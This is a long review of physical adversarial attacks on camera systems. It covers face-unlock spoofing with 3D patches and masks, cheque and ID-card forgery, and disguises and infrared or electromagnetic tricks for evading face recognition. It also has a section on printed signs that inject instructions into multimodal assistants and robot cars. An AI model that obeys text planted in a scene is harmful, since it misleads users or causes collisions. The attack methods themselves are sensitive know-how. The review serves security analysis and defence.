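S is the shape of the face and T its colouring, and S̄ and T̄ are their averages. The B terms hold typical differences in identity, expression and colouring, and α, β and τ set how much of each to add. The program therefore adjusts only 224 numbers, and nearly every result still resembles part of a face. Moving each point on the surface separately would mean adjusting tens of thousands of positions, and it often produced jagged shapes. Restricting the search to face-like patterns also tends to make the attack transfer better, as explained earlier.

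The researchers compared these patches with flat ones in digital tests on 400 pairs of people. The table gives impersonation success for patches that were computed on ArcFace and cover the eyes and nose. The last column gives results for a commercial face recognition service whose model the researchers could not see.

| Attack | MobileFace | CosFace | ResNet50 | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
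| Flat, no physical conditions | 66.50% | 49.25% | 49.50% | 10.75% |
| Flat, expectation over transformation | 87.75% | 73.75% | 79.00% | 36.25% |
| 3D, surface points moved individually | 86.00% | 83.50% | 78.25% | 75.00% |
| 3D, morphable model | 95.00% | 82.00% | 93.75% | 87.00% |

On the three research models, the better flat attack did nearly as well as the 3D ones. Against the commercial service, the flat attack's success rate fell to 36%, while the morphable-model attack still reached 87%. Anyone who tested the flat patch only on research models would have greatly overestimated how well it would work against the service.

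However, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a 3D shape. The flat attacks could change each colour value by at most 40 levels out of 255, while the morphable-model attack had a different kind of limit and started from the target's features. In a separate digital test with ResNet50 as the surrogate, 3D patches fooled the commercial service in 41.5% of cases when they started from the attacker's face and in 84.75% when they started from the target's face. The better flat attack reached 33.5% on the same collection of photographs. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from copying the target's features, at least when no depth sensor is involved.

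For the physical tests, the researchers made patches for 50 pairs of attackers and targets. On three commercial recognition services, the average similarity to the target rose from 22 to 82, 9 to 84 and 24 to 75 out of 100. These averages don't show how many pairs exceeded a match threshold. Four commercial liveness services accepted 46, 48, 41 and 48 of the 50 pairs. The researchers submitted images to the services, so the tests did not include a phone's own depth sensor.

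The researchers then tried the patches on four complete devices, two phones and two access control systems. All four had depth cameras and checked both identity and liveness. On three of them, the researchers tested only ten randomly chosen pairs each, because they had to load the targets' faces one at a time and had limited resources.

With so few trials, chance has a large effect on the result. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For a measured rate p in n trials, one standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the limits

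(p + z²/2n ± z √[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ]) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 3 successes in 10 trials, this is (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or 11% to 60%.

| Device | Successful pairs | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-1 | 23 of 50 | 46% | 33–60% |
| S-2 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| S-3 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 40–89% |
| S-4 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |

A true rate of 50% on every device would fit all four results, so the test doesn't establish which device is safest. RealAI had no successes on the one iPhone it tested, but the same formula gives an interval from 0% to 79%, so that result proves little. Face ID's use of depth and infrared data is a much better reason to expect it to resist printed glasses.

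Yang and colleagues don't disclose which of the four devices are phones. S-1 is probably an access control system, because the researchers could load the targets' faces in batches and read similarity scores, which phones don't normally allow. If so, the phones are two of the other three devices, and the patches opened them for between 9 and 13 of 20 pairs in total. The confidence intervals for those two figures together span 26% to 82%. The result is strong evidence that the patches could open at least one phone with a depth camera, but it is a poor estimate of how often they would.

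On S-1, the patches exceeded the match threshold for 33 of the 50 pairs. The liveness check stopped 10 of those 33, or 30%, and the other 23 passed both checks. The separate liveness services had rejected only 4% to 18% of all pairs. S-1's depth camera may explain some of the difference, or the patches that matched best may have looked less natural.

Each result comes from a different pair of people and a newly made patch, so the test is closer to what a thief would face than one based on many photographs of the same glasses. But the researchers report only one outcome per pair, without the number of attempts. If some pairs needed more than five attempts, not all of the successes would have been possible on a phone with Face ID's five-attempt limit.

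The physical tests also lack a control with an unoptimised 3D print of the target's eyes and nose. The researchers compared the patches only with the attackers' bare faces, so a plain print might have worked just as well as some of the patches.

### Full masks

More recent tests suggest that a good copy of the owner's face can be enough to fool face unlock. In *UiAs*, a preprint from August 2026, Chen, Lyu and colleagues tested custom masks on phones from three makers and tablets from a fourth. A participant wore a mask that reproduced the owner's appearance and facial shape, and the researchers did not compute an adversarial pattern.

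| Maker | Success rate | 95% interval if based on 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A (phones) | 63% | 46–78% |
| B (phones) | 83% | 66–93% |
| C (phones) | 37% | 22–54% |
| D (tablets) | 73% | 56–86% |

The preprint describes three phone models from each maker and 30 attempts on each device, which would be 90 attempts per maker. But all four published rates are exact multiples of one thirtieth, so each may come from only 30 attempts. Repeated attempts with the same mask are also not independent, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

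Flat fakes failed on all the devices in this test, whereas photographs unlocked most of the phones in the consumer tests. Chen and colleagues may have chosen more secure phones, but their flat fakes may also have been poor. The fakes failed even against AdaFace and FaceNet, two open recognition models that should usually match a good photograph of the right person. A better photograph might therefore have fooled some of the devices.

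Earlier masks did less well. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) cites a study that tested custom silicone masks of eight people on two commercial recognition systems. The systems accepted up to 28% of the mask attacks at a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, and none at 1 in 10,000. Android's limit for false acceptances is stricter, at 1 in 50,000, yet Chen and colleagues' masks unlocked phones and tablets. Their masks may have been better likenesses, or the devices may have tolerated more change in a face than those two systems did.

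In Yang and colleagues' test, the computed patches worked for 39 of 80 pairs (49%) across four devices. The masks worked in 64% of attempts on average. The devices, people and ways of counting differ too much to rank the two methods, but there is no sign in these figures that optimising a patch works better than faithfully copying the whole face. Chen and colleagues put the price of a mask at about $2,000, and each mask fits only one target, so masks suit an attacker who is after one particular person's phone better than a thief who steals phones at random.

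Some recent experiments use a phone's camera without testing whether the phone unlocks. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), researchers showed photographs of 50 people on a laptop screen and recaptured them with a phone camera. This made the conditions easy to repeat but left out live faces.

### Unlocking a phone and approving a payment

A thief who opens a phone with a photograph usually can't use the same photograph to spend money. Speight reports that most UK banking apps and Google Wallet detect weak face unlock and require a fingerprint or PIN instead. Biometric Update's *Many smartphones don't detect face biometrics spoofs or properly warn consumers* states more broadly that banking apps and wallets no longer accept 2D face recognition on Android. Recent Pixels, which have Class 3 face unlock, are an exception.

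According to Which?, Google Wallet users in the UK could make contactless payments of up to £45 in 2023 without unlocking the phone. Larger payments required a Class 3 biometric or another secure method, which ruled out weak face unlock. A photograph that fooled weak face unlock would therefore not have helped a thief make either kind of payment.

The thief can still do serious harm, for example by using the owner's email account to reset other passwords. Google Wallet may show recent purchases and the last four digits of bank cards, which could help the thief answer a bank's security questions. Banks also send codes by text message, so a thief who can read them may get access to the owner's money without approving a payment by face.

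Which? criticised Motorola and OnePlus for inadequate warnings on a combined 27 phone models. Motorola told Which? that its phones require a manual code after a restart or more than four hours without use, according to Speight. A thief with a photograph would have to act before the code is required. Motorola also said it built face unlock mainly for convenience. OnePlus said users must read a notice before they turn the feature on, warning that a similar-looking person or object could occasionally fool the camera.

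A successful impersonation is worth more on an iPhone or a recent Pixel, because the owner's face can also approve payments. These phones rejected the printed photographs, so an attacker would need something better, such as a mask or a computed patch. Yang et al. and Chen et al. withheld the names of the phones they unlocked and reported no test of payments, so their results don't show whether the attacks would work on phones that accept a face for payment.

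According to Kang, the RealAI team also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps and opened a bank account online while impersonating someone else. A bank that checks a new customer's face uses its own software or a supplier's, so a secure face unlock on the phone does not protect the bank.

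## Phone vision beyond faces: documents, objects and camera assistants

A bank that opens accounts by selfie also needs a picture of the customer's identity card, and its app may later scan cheques with the same camera. Other apps identify products, identify banknotes for blind users, or answer questions about a scene. None of these tasks involves a stored face or a match threshold. How hard they are to attack depends largely on who gains from an error and what that person controls.

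| Task | Who gains from an error | Controls the object? | Controls the camera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depositing a cheque | The depositor | Yes | Yes |
| Proving identity remotely | A fraudster using a false name | Yes | Yes |
| Recognising goods at a till | The shopper | Yes | No, the shop does |
| Identifying a banknote | The person who hands it over | Until the handover | No, the victim does |
| Answering questions about a scene | Someone who has placed text there | Only the text | No, the user does |

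### Cheques

An attacker depositing a cheque by phone can lay it flat, choose the light, hold the phone square to it and retake the picture. Changes in angle and light, which weaken attacks that use patterned glasses, are therefore hardly a problem here, and the main obstacle is the software that reads the amount.

Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, attacked check-reading software licensed from companies that supply most of the major US banks. Such software first converts the picture to pure black and white. This removes any faint change, so an attacker has to flip whole pixels from black to white or back. The researchers' program looked for the flips that most reduced the software's confidence in the true amount. It changed pixels only at the edges of black areas, where people are less likely to notice.

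A cheque states the amount twice, in numbers and in words. Separate models read the two, and the system flags the cheque if their readings differ or their confidence is low. Suppose an attacker can make each model misread half of all cheques, independently, and each error is equally likely to produce any of ten wrong amounts. Both models would then give the same wrong amount for only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.5% of cheques. To improve on this, the researchers looked for a wrong amount that both models scored as plausible and pushed both towards it.

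The attacks succeeded on 19 of 111 cheques (17%). Both models read one cheque for $401 as $701, each with at least 80% confidence. In the successful high-confidence attacks, the program flipped an average of about 12 pixels in the numbers and 15 in the words. Tesseract, an open-source text reader with no second field to compare, was much easier to fool. For about half of 100 short printed words, flipping a single pixel made it read a different English word.

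The cheque attacks used image files, and the researchers reported no printed cheque or real deposit. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, one pixel covers about 0.15 mm of a 15 cm cheque. A new photograph would divide the paper into pixels slightly differently, so many of the pixel flips would probably disappear. Balkanski and colleagues suggested feeding the file to the app in place of the camera's picture, which would make this an injection attack.

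The search also averaged about 1,600 queries for the numbers and 8,800 for the words, and it relied on confidence scores that a banking app has no reason to show customers. Thousands of trial deposits would attract attention, so a criminal would need a copy of the bank's software or a good surrogate.

### Identity documents

A fraudster who photographs an identity card has the same control over the scene, but may need only an ordinary forgery rather than an adversarial example. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of 53 publications, describes how image generators have made forgeries cheap. A service called OnlyFake sold pictures of passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and these could pass identity checks on major platforms. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 pictures.

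A phone camera misses much of what makes a genuine card hard to copy. An examiner holding the card can feel raised features and check inks that react to ultraviolet light, and a good scanner preserves microprinting. A phone picture can contain traces of a printer or screen, but blur, uneven light and compression may hide them. Holograms change as the card tilts, so a video could in principle test them, but *Verification of Dynamic Holographic Behavior in Identity Documents* (2026) describes existing methods as insufficient for practical use. None of them checked whether a hologram passed through the right intermediate states.

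For *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images* (2021), researchers used neural networks to replace the text on an identity card with ten other sets of personal details. They printed and rescanned the forgeries, then tested them on commercial document checks from Baidu, Tencent and Face++. The paper called for immediate research into detecting such forgeries. Ten cards are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a bank would normally also compare the card with a selfie.

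Das and colleagues tested publicly available models on computer-generated cards of a kind the models had not seen. At settings meant for security use, even the strongest models accepted more than 25% of the fakes. If banks' checks performed equally badly and attempts were independent, a fraudster applying to five banks would have about a 76% chance of getting a card accepted at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because banks may use better private models and can compare the details with other records.

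### Products, banknotes and handwritten labels

At an automatic till, a shopper gains if the camera mistakes an expensive item for a cheap one. A survey of physical attacks by Wang, Liu and colleagues describes patches that look like trademarks and mislead product recognition models. The shopper controls the item, but the patch has to work under the shop's camera and lighting. A till that also weighs the item can compare its weight with that of the product the camera identified.

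*Smart App Attack*, the study of apps with adapted public models, includes a banknote reader that could help people with poor sight. The attack made it misread 28 of 50 inputs (56%), compared with about 23% for an earlier attack. A traffic sign app misread 38 of 50. These counts don't measure how often a single marked banknote would fool the app. To profit, a cheat would have to hand over a 100-rupee note that the app reads as 500. The pattern would have to work however the victim held the phone, and it would have to survive being printed and photographed, which many patterns in the 2016 phone-camera experiment did not.

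Handwritten words can also mislead a model, and this attack requires no computation. For *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), nine people used nine different smartphones to take 1,162 pictures of everyday objects beside sticky notes with unrelated words, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The pictures cover 660 kinds of object. The researchers tested 99 models that turn both pictures and words into embeddings. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, based on which had the higher cosine similarity to the picture.

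The notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The test made the attack easier, because the word on the note was always one of the two permitted answers. One OpenAI model's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%, so it chose the word on the note about twice as often as the object. Results varied widely among larger models that can answer questions in sentences. GPT-4o fell from 99.5% to 96.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 99.3% to 91.1%, while one version of LLaVA, an open model, fell from 98% to 40%.

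### How text in a scene steers an assistant

A multimodal assistant takes a picture and a question and writes an answer. If the picture contains text, the model may treat it as an instruction, because it can't reliably separate the user's request from words in the picture. Researchers call this prompt injection. The attacker may be a competitor who wants the assistant to describe a product unfavorably, or someone who wants a user to take the wrong route. They can place text in the scene but don't hold the camera, and usually don't know what the user will ask.

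The attacker therefore wants a text t that works for many likely questions q:

maximise over t: E_q [ A( f(q, x_t) ) ]

Here x_t is the scene with the text in it, f is the assistant's answer, and A is 1 if the answer serves the attacker and 0 otherwise. The average is similar to expectation over transformation, but is taken over possible questions instead of possible views. For example, a sign near a staircase would have to work whether the user asks about obstacles or the way out.

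Unlike an optimised pattern, printed text works through its meaning. Its exact colours matter less, and it can survive printing and camera processing as long as the model can still read it. It can also affect many models, since they all learn to read, and the attacker needs neither gradients nor a surrogate. The disadvantage is that people can read it too, although Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, also considered text in languages the user doesn't understand.

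The two methods can be combined. In *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a program chose the wording of a sign and then its colours. In one task, GPT-4o had to pick a safe rooftop for a drone to land on. Optimised colours with poorly chosen words led it to the wrong roof in 6% of cases, well-chosen words in plain colours did so in 26%, and the two together did so in 73%. In a task about finding a police car, the corresponding rates were 0%, 87% and 92%. Wording mattered more in both tasks, but colour also made a large difference in the first.

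### Tests through real cameras

*SceneTAP* (2024) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to test misleading text on such assistants in the physical world. Burbano and colleagues later placed printed signs in front of a small robot car that sent camera images to a model for driving decisions. When another vehicle blocked the way, GPT-4o incorrectly output a decision to drive on in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle, and 93% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL, an open model, were 17%, 54% and 42%.

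The RealAI glasses demonstration lacked a control like the comparison without a sign. In one example, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned a possible collision and then gave the sign as a reason to proceed. UC Santa Cruz's account of the research, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), calls this type of attack "environmental indirect prompt injection".

Two studies from 2026 varied distance and angle. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues also used a vehicle with a camera. Li and colleagues took more than 200 pictures of indoor scenes with Meta smart glasses and gave them to 12 models. The table shows how often the text changed the answer as the attacker intended.

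| Study and model | 1 m | 2 m | Farthest distance | Straight on | Widest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, GPT-4o | 93% | 91% | 36% at 5 m | 93% | 12% at 60° |
| Ling and colleagues, Llama 3.2 90B | 81% | 67% | 5% at 5 m | 67% | 3% at 60° |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | 26% | 5% | 0% at 2.5 m | 15% | 11% at 45° |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 43% | 29% at 2.5 m | 44% | 41% at 45° |
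| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-235B | 67% | 50% | 29% at 2.5 m | 61% | 52% at 45° |

The text worked less well from a distance or at an angle, as patterned accessories do. Ling and colleagues describe their attack as highly robust to changes of viewpoint. Their figures support this up to 45 degrees, where the attack succeeded in 53% to 82% of cases, but at 60 degrees its success rate was at most 31% on any model. Blur from driving over rough ground cut the success rate against GPT-4o from 93% to 30%. Darkness mattered much less, with success rates of 55% to 97% at night.

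GPT-4o followed the text far more often in Ling and colleagues' study than in Li and colleagues', even at the same distance. Ling and colleagues' models had to steer a vehicle by what they observed, and text in the scene could easily be mistaken for navigation information. The researchers also gave each model a name, after finding that models were more likely to follow text that matched their assumed identity. Li and colleagues' models answered questions about ordinary scenes. For directions, a wrong answer counted as a success only if the model did not attribute it to the text.

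Most of Li and colleagues' rates for a given distance are multiples of 1/42, which suggests about 42 pictures for each. GPT-4o's 0% at 2.5 m could then reflect a true rate of up to about 8%. Results also varied by task. In bright pictures taken within 2 m, Qwen3-VL-235B failed every time at describing a scene, giving directions or judging whether a path was safe, while neither Claude model ever gave the wrong direction. The paper's abstract understates these results by giving 60% as the highest real-world success rate.

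Both studies mainly used models from 2024 and 2025, and neither tested a complete consumer assistant. *Evil Vizier* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistant in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. A sticker on a packet of biscuits led it to name a different brand and give the wrong calorie count. Text on a screen led it to announce a shop's discount when the user had asked for a description. The paper reports a few examples but no success rate. The assistant also gave no warning in two scenes that nobody had tampered with, a phone lying among dirty dishes and a metal spoon in a microwave.

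### Checks that limit the damage

Human review works well against the altered cheques because people can still read the amount, so a bank employee who checked the $401 cheque would see the error immediately. Review is weaker against forged identity cards, because forgers design them to convince people. Das and colleagues note that examiners vary, and they advise against relying on visual inspection alone.

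Reading the chip in a card is a stronger check, because the chip proves its origin cryptographically, which a copied picture can't do. But many remote services can't read the chip. Even when they can, a fraudster may be able to relay signals from a genuine chip held elsewhere.

To protect assistants, Li and colleagues built a filter that finds text in the picture, uses a language model to score how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious ones. It cut Qwen3-VL-235B's three failure rates from 100% to between 12% and 15%. The researchers call the filter a prototype that still needs testing against more varied attacks. Ling and colleagues found that hiding all text gave the best protection, but a blind user may need the assistant to read the hidden signs. Hiding only text with suspicious keywords kept more of the useful signs but missed attacks in ordinary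 wording. No filter of this kind can recognise a false exit sign that looks real, and such a sign would also mislead people.

If an assistant can also make payments or send messages, it can ask the user to confirm before it acts. This helps if the user sees the amount and the recipient and can check them against something other than the assistant's description. Confirmation doesn't help when the wrong answer itself causes the harm, as when a blind person asks whether the stairs are clear. A separate measurement is more useful there because it can reveal an error in the first. In the robot-car test, a distance sensor able to stop the car could have prevented a collision whatever was written on the sign.

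## Avoiding recognition at doors and by surveillance cameras

Someone who wants to pass a surveillance camera unrecognised has an easier goal than a phone thief but less control over the scene. The camera photographs them many times from changing angles, there may be a second camera nearby, and a guard may be watching. A scarf or an ordinary mask is the simplest disguise, so a computed pattern is useful only if it hides the wearer better than plain covering or works where people can't cover their faces.

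### What a door does with an unknown face

An office door usually opens only for enrolled people, so an attacker who avoids recognition stays outside. Avoiding recognition might still help an employee who follows a colleague in and wants to leave no record, or a saboteur who wants to lock staff out.

*The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes gates at some stadiums and exhibition halls that open only when the camera detects a face that is not on a list of banned people. Hiding the face completely therefore doesn't get a banned person in. They have to show a face that the software can detect but can't match to the list.

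Against a street camera, plain covering works well unless it makes a passer-by or a police officer suspicious.

### Thirty frames instead of one

In the forehead-patch test described earlier, ArcFace misidentified the wearers in roughly two thirds of frames. Suppose a disguise works in 65% of frames and the camera takes 30 of them. If the frames were independent, the chance that the disguise worked in every one would be

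0.65³⁰ ≈ 0.000002

or about 2 in a million. A system that raised an alert after a single correct match would almost never miss the wearer.

Real frames are not independent, because two pictures taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same pose and light, and the pattern and the stored face don't change. In an extreme example from *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, interference made VeriLook, a commercial matcher, fail for 11 of 50 people, on every frame of each person's eight-second clip. The clips showed still photographs on a laptop screen, so their frames were more alike than those of a person walking.

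Operators also have reason not to act on a single match. If the false acceptance rate is 1%, a stranger has a 26% chance of matching a particular wanted person at least once in 30 independent frames. Many systems therefore wait for several matches. The table shows how three such rules would work on a disguised person whom the software recognises in 35% of frames on average.

| Alert after | 35% chance of a match in every frame | 12.5% in the first 20 frames, 80% in the last 10 | 35% of people match in all frames, the rest in none |
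|---|---|---|---|
| One match | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| Seven matches in 30 frames | 94% | 98% | 35% |
| Seven matches within one of three blocks of ten | 8% | 88% | 35% |

The block rule catches 8% of disguised people if the matches are spread evenly across the frames, but 88% if most of the matches come in the last ten frames, as the person nears the camera. The average share of recognised frames is therefore not enough to predict how often an operator would get an alert.

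Software can also average the embeddings from all the frames of a person walking past, or use only the sharpest frontal picture. Averaging cancels errors that vary between frames, such as those caused by blur, but not the effect of a pattern that shifts every embedding in the same direction. Using only the best picture makes shadows and a turned head much less useful for avoiding recognition.

### Masks, make-up and face paint

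Three studies tested disguises on people and compared each with an unoptimised version. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) used pandemic-style face masks printed with a computed pattern. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues, 2021) used cosmetics in everyday colours. *Adversarial Camouflage* (March 2026) used painted stripes and chevrons. The table shows how often the software still recognised the wearer.

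| Disguise | Nothing on the face | Unoptimised version | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabric face mask | 74.8% | 53.0% (plain blue mask) | 5.7% |
| Make-up | 47.6% | 33.7% (random make-up) | 1.2% |
| Face paint, average of ten models | 99.5% | 94.9% (random pattern) | 80.2% |

The masks and the make-up prevented recognition much better than the paint, but the conditions differed. The first two rows show the share of video frames in which the software recognised people walking along a corridor. The paint results come from good photographs of people standing still, in which faces are much easier to recognise.

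**Masks.** In the mask study, 30 people walked past one corridor camera seven times, each time wearing a different mask or none. The researchers had white-box access to the ArcFace model, and the system raised an alert when it recognised someone in seven out of ten frames. It identified only one of the 30 people when they wore the fabric adversarial mask, but at least 25 when they wore each of the other masks.

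Two of those comparison masks showed the lower half of another person's face. They cut the share of recognised frames to about 30%, yet at most five of their 30 wearers avoided an alert. At a 30% match rate, ten independent frames would include at least seven matches only about 1% of the time. A long walk contains many overlapping sets of ten frames, which raises the chance of an alert, and the matches probably also came in clusters.

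Plain masks did badly partly because the researchers had stored extra pictures of each participant with an ordinary mask added digitally. In a separate test on image files, adding such pictures raised the average similarity for blue-masked faces from 0.40 to 0.55. The corridor system's match threshold was 0.38, so without the extra pictures a plain mask might have hidden many more people. Whether a computed pattern is worth using therefore depends on how well the operator has prepared for ordinary masks.

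An operator who expects the pattern can also remove much of its effect. When Zolfi and colleagues used software to paste a plain blue mask over the adversarial one in the corridor pictures, recognition rose from 5.7% to 57.3% of frames. One pattern works for any wearer, so anyone could print it from a shared file, but operators could use the same file to learn what to look for. A face mask might also attract more attention now than it did in 2021.

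**Make-up.** The make-up study is a stronger test of an attack on a hidden model, because the researchers chose the make-up using FaceNet and tested it against ArcFace. A make-up artist copied each design from a digital picture, and twenty people walked past two corridor cameras with different angles and lighting. The random make-up was on average slightly more intense than the adversarial make-up, so the amount of make-up doesn't explain the result. However, the researchers didn't compare make-up with a hat, scarf or mask, and the cameras recognised even bare faces in fewer than half of the frames.

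Although the average was only 1.2%, the system recognised eight of the 20 people in at least one frame despite the adversarial make-up. It recognised four people from one camera and five from the other, with only one person in both groups, so the second camera nearly doubled the number recognised.

The published percentages imply about 100 detected faces per walk. If each had an independent 1.2% chance of a match, the system would have recognised about 14 people at least once. It recognised eight, and the difference is a rough measure of how strongly the matches clustered.

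Guetta and colleagues required seven recognised frames before an alert, to limit false alarms. Nobody wearing adversarial make-up reached that threshold, although the person recognised most often was only one frame short, at six of 115 frames (5.2%). An operator who acted on any single match would have caught 40% of the people wearing the make-up.

The researchers judged the strength of the make-up by how colourful it was, which doesn't show whether a guard would notice it. According to *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (2024), ordinary make-up such as mascara or jawline shading may make a face easier to detect by emphasising the features that detectors look for, and observers can see from bold patterns that the wearer is hiding.

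*Adversarial Camouflage* tested face-paint patterns against ten recognition models, using 1,120 photographs of 20 people in five poses and at two distances. With the most effective pattern, accuracy ranged from 49% on one version of FaceNet to 97% on a small ArcFace-style network, and five of the ten models stayed above 90%. A random pattern had much less effect, so optimising the pattern made a difference.

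Simulation greatly exaggerated the effect of the paint. When the researchers used an image generator to add the pattern to photographs, average accuracy fell to 26%, compared with 80% when the same pattern was painted on real faces. They attribute part of the difference to the high quality of their photographs. They also acknowledge that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity.

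Several participants also reported anecdotally that Face ID would not unlock their phones while they wore the paint. The researchers suggest that Apple's threshold may be strict enough for a modest drop in similarity to cause a rejection.

### A phone screen held near the mouth

A phone can display a new pattern in seconds, unlike face paint or a printed mask. Leonenkova and colleagues tested patterns shown on a phone against a commercial face recognition camera in March 2026. They computed the patterns on three public models, without access to the camera's own model. Their server took between ten minutes and an hour to produce a set of patterns from a portrait.

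The 125 trials per method mentioned earlier came from five volunteers, who each tried five personal patches five times. An attack counted as successful if the camera did not correctly identify the volunteer. The two new methods succeeded in 56% and 48% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three earlier types of patch displayed in the same way.

The face-mask pattern by Zolfi and colleagues, one of the earlier patches, reached 28%, although it had hidden 29 of 30 people in the corridor test. The drop can't be attributed to the commercial camera alone, because a phone screen covers much less of the face than a mask and has a different shape.

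The researchers say that a phone showing a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern did not prevent recognition. This is the right way to test the effect of covering alone, because any phone in front of the mouth hides part of the face. But they give no success rates for these screens. A control with 125 trials would have shown whether covering the mouth accounts for none of the 56% or for a noticeable part of it.

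Repeated checks also make the attack less likely to succeed. A 56% success rate would fall to 31% if the attacker had to fool the camera in two independent looks, and to about 6% with five. The trials reused the same five faces and 25 patches per method, so the real figures for one person could be much better or worse. The study did not test proprietary defences, though the researchers informed the manufacturer of their findings.

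Holding a phone near the mouth can look like recording a voice message, so a guard may not notice anything odd. The method suits a door better than a street because the pattern loses detail with distance. With the illustrative camera used earlier, a screen 7 cm wide would be only about 20 pixels across at 5 metres.

When a door camera fails to identify someone correctly, the door stays shut if the camera finds no match, but if it mistakes the person for another employee, the door may open and the system may record the wrong name. The success rate counts both outcomes, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could enter under someone else's name.

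### Invisible light

Cameras can record some light that people can't see, so an attacker can try to change the picture without alerting anyone nearby. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used small infrared lights on the peak of a cap. In their laser paper, Wang and colleagues criticise that work as small in scale and argue that the dodging attack in *Invisible Mask* essentially stopped the software from finding a face. This would not help at a gate that has to detect an acceptable face.

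Such devices can also stop working when software improves. Privacy Visor, an earlier pair of glasses with infrared lights, was meant to hide the wearer from face detectors. In the laser paper's tests, two newer detectors both found the faces in published pictures of the glasses.

One device, a pair of glasses with a small infrared laser, is designed to prevent a camera system from recognising the wearer while still letting it detect a face. The laser part costs under $100. It has to point directly at the camera from 20 to 60 cm away, and the threat model covers only situations where no person is watching.

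Even at that distance, the attack works only within a narrow range of brightness. The system recognises the wearer if the light is too weak and finds no face if it is too strong. In a trial without prior calculation, five people each tried 190 brightness levels, and on average only 9.4% of the levels hid the wearer's identity. A level that worked for one person could make the system mistake another person for someone else or fail to detect a face.

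To narrow the search, the researchers simulated the laser's effect on the attacker's picture before the attempt. They cite an 80% success rate within eight seconds as an example for the version designed for an attacker who knows the model, the face database and the camera. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cross the whole working range in 0.3 seconds, so the glasses suit someone standing at a terminal rather than someone passing a street camera.

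Testing levels at the terminal is also riskier for a dodger than for an impersonator. An impersonator who fails can keep trying if the door allows it. As Wang and colleagues point out, a single ineffective level may trigger the alert the dodger is trying to avoid.

In *Omni-Angle Assault*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) put ultraviolet emitters on a hat. Their method, UVHat, models the lights on the curved surface of the head and uses machine learning to choose their arrangement. They report a substantially higher success rate than earlier attacks against models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. They also report success from several angles, which matters more for a person walking past a camera than for someone facing a terminal. The emitters need power, and a filter that blocks ultraviolet would be an obvious countermeasure, since ordinary face recognition does not need that light.

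Operators of night-time cameras can't use the same remedy against infrared attacks, because those cameras depend on infrared light. An attacker may also be able to use a patch instead of a lamp. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* describes a patch against near-infrared systems that succeeded in an average of 82.46% of physical tests, compared with 64.18% for earlier methods.

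### Electromagnetic interference

Interference can also enter a camera through its electronics. In the July 2026 study that included VeriLook, researchers placed a wire loop around an unopened Samsung phone, within about 3 cm of it, and the loop's field added faint vertical lines to the camera's pictures. The equipment, including the phone, cost about $3,400, and they estimate that cheaper versions would bring the total to roughly $400.

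The effect depended heavily on the recognition model. The table shows how often the models failed to match pictures of the same person, with thresholds set for a false acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Model | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Two larger ArcFace models | 0% | 0% |
| Three older or smaller models | 5–6% | 8% |
| VeriLook | 0% | 22% |
| A model based on DINOv3, a general image network | 0.7% | 100% |

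A system built on one of the two larger ArcFace models would therefore have been unaffected by this particular kind of interference. The researchers credit ArcFace's training method, but the models also differ in size and training data, so the cause is uncertain. The tests compared frames from the same clip, whereas a door system compares a new picture with a clean stored one, so failure rates at a real door could be higher.

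Someone who can hold a loop within 3 cm of a lens could also cover the lens with tape. Unlike tape, interference leaves no visible trace and stops when the attacker switches it off, so an operator might blame a faulty camera. But the loop can't reach a camera on a high ceiling. The researchers also calculate that members of the public should stay at least 2.1 feet (about 64 cm) from the loop's centre during prolonged exposure, which is farther than many people stand from a door terminal. The method seems better suited to sabotaging a camera than to hiding one person in a crowd.

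### Privacy and security

The security objection to this research is that a method for hiding bystanders from cameras would also hide a wanted criminal. *Invisible Mask* describes a hypothetical criminal whom police are looking for with software that searches live camera feeds. The police don't watch every video themselves, so the criminal only has to defeat the software. A veil would attract attention that an ordinary-looking cap would not.

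The privacy argument starts with people who are not suspected of anything. *Adversarial Camouflage* points out that most privacy tools alter a photograph before its owner posts it, so they don't help when a stranger or a street camera takes the picture. The paper proposes its patterns for lawful protests and public parades, to make mass surveillance more expensive, but does not promise complete anonymity. The Luxembourg Army funded the work, and the researchers also mention military uses.

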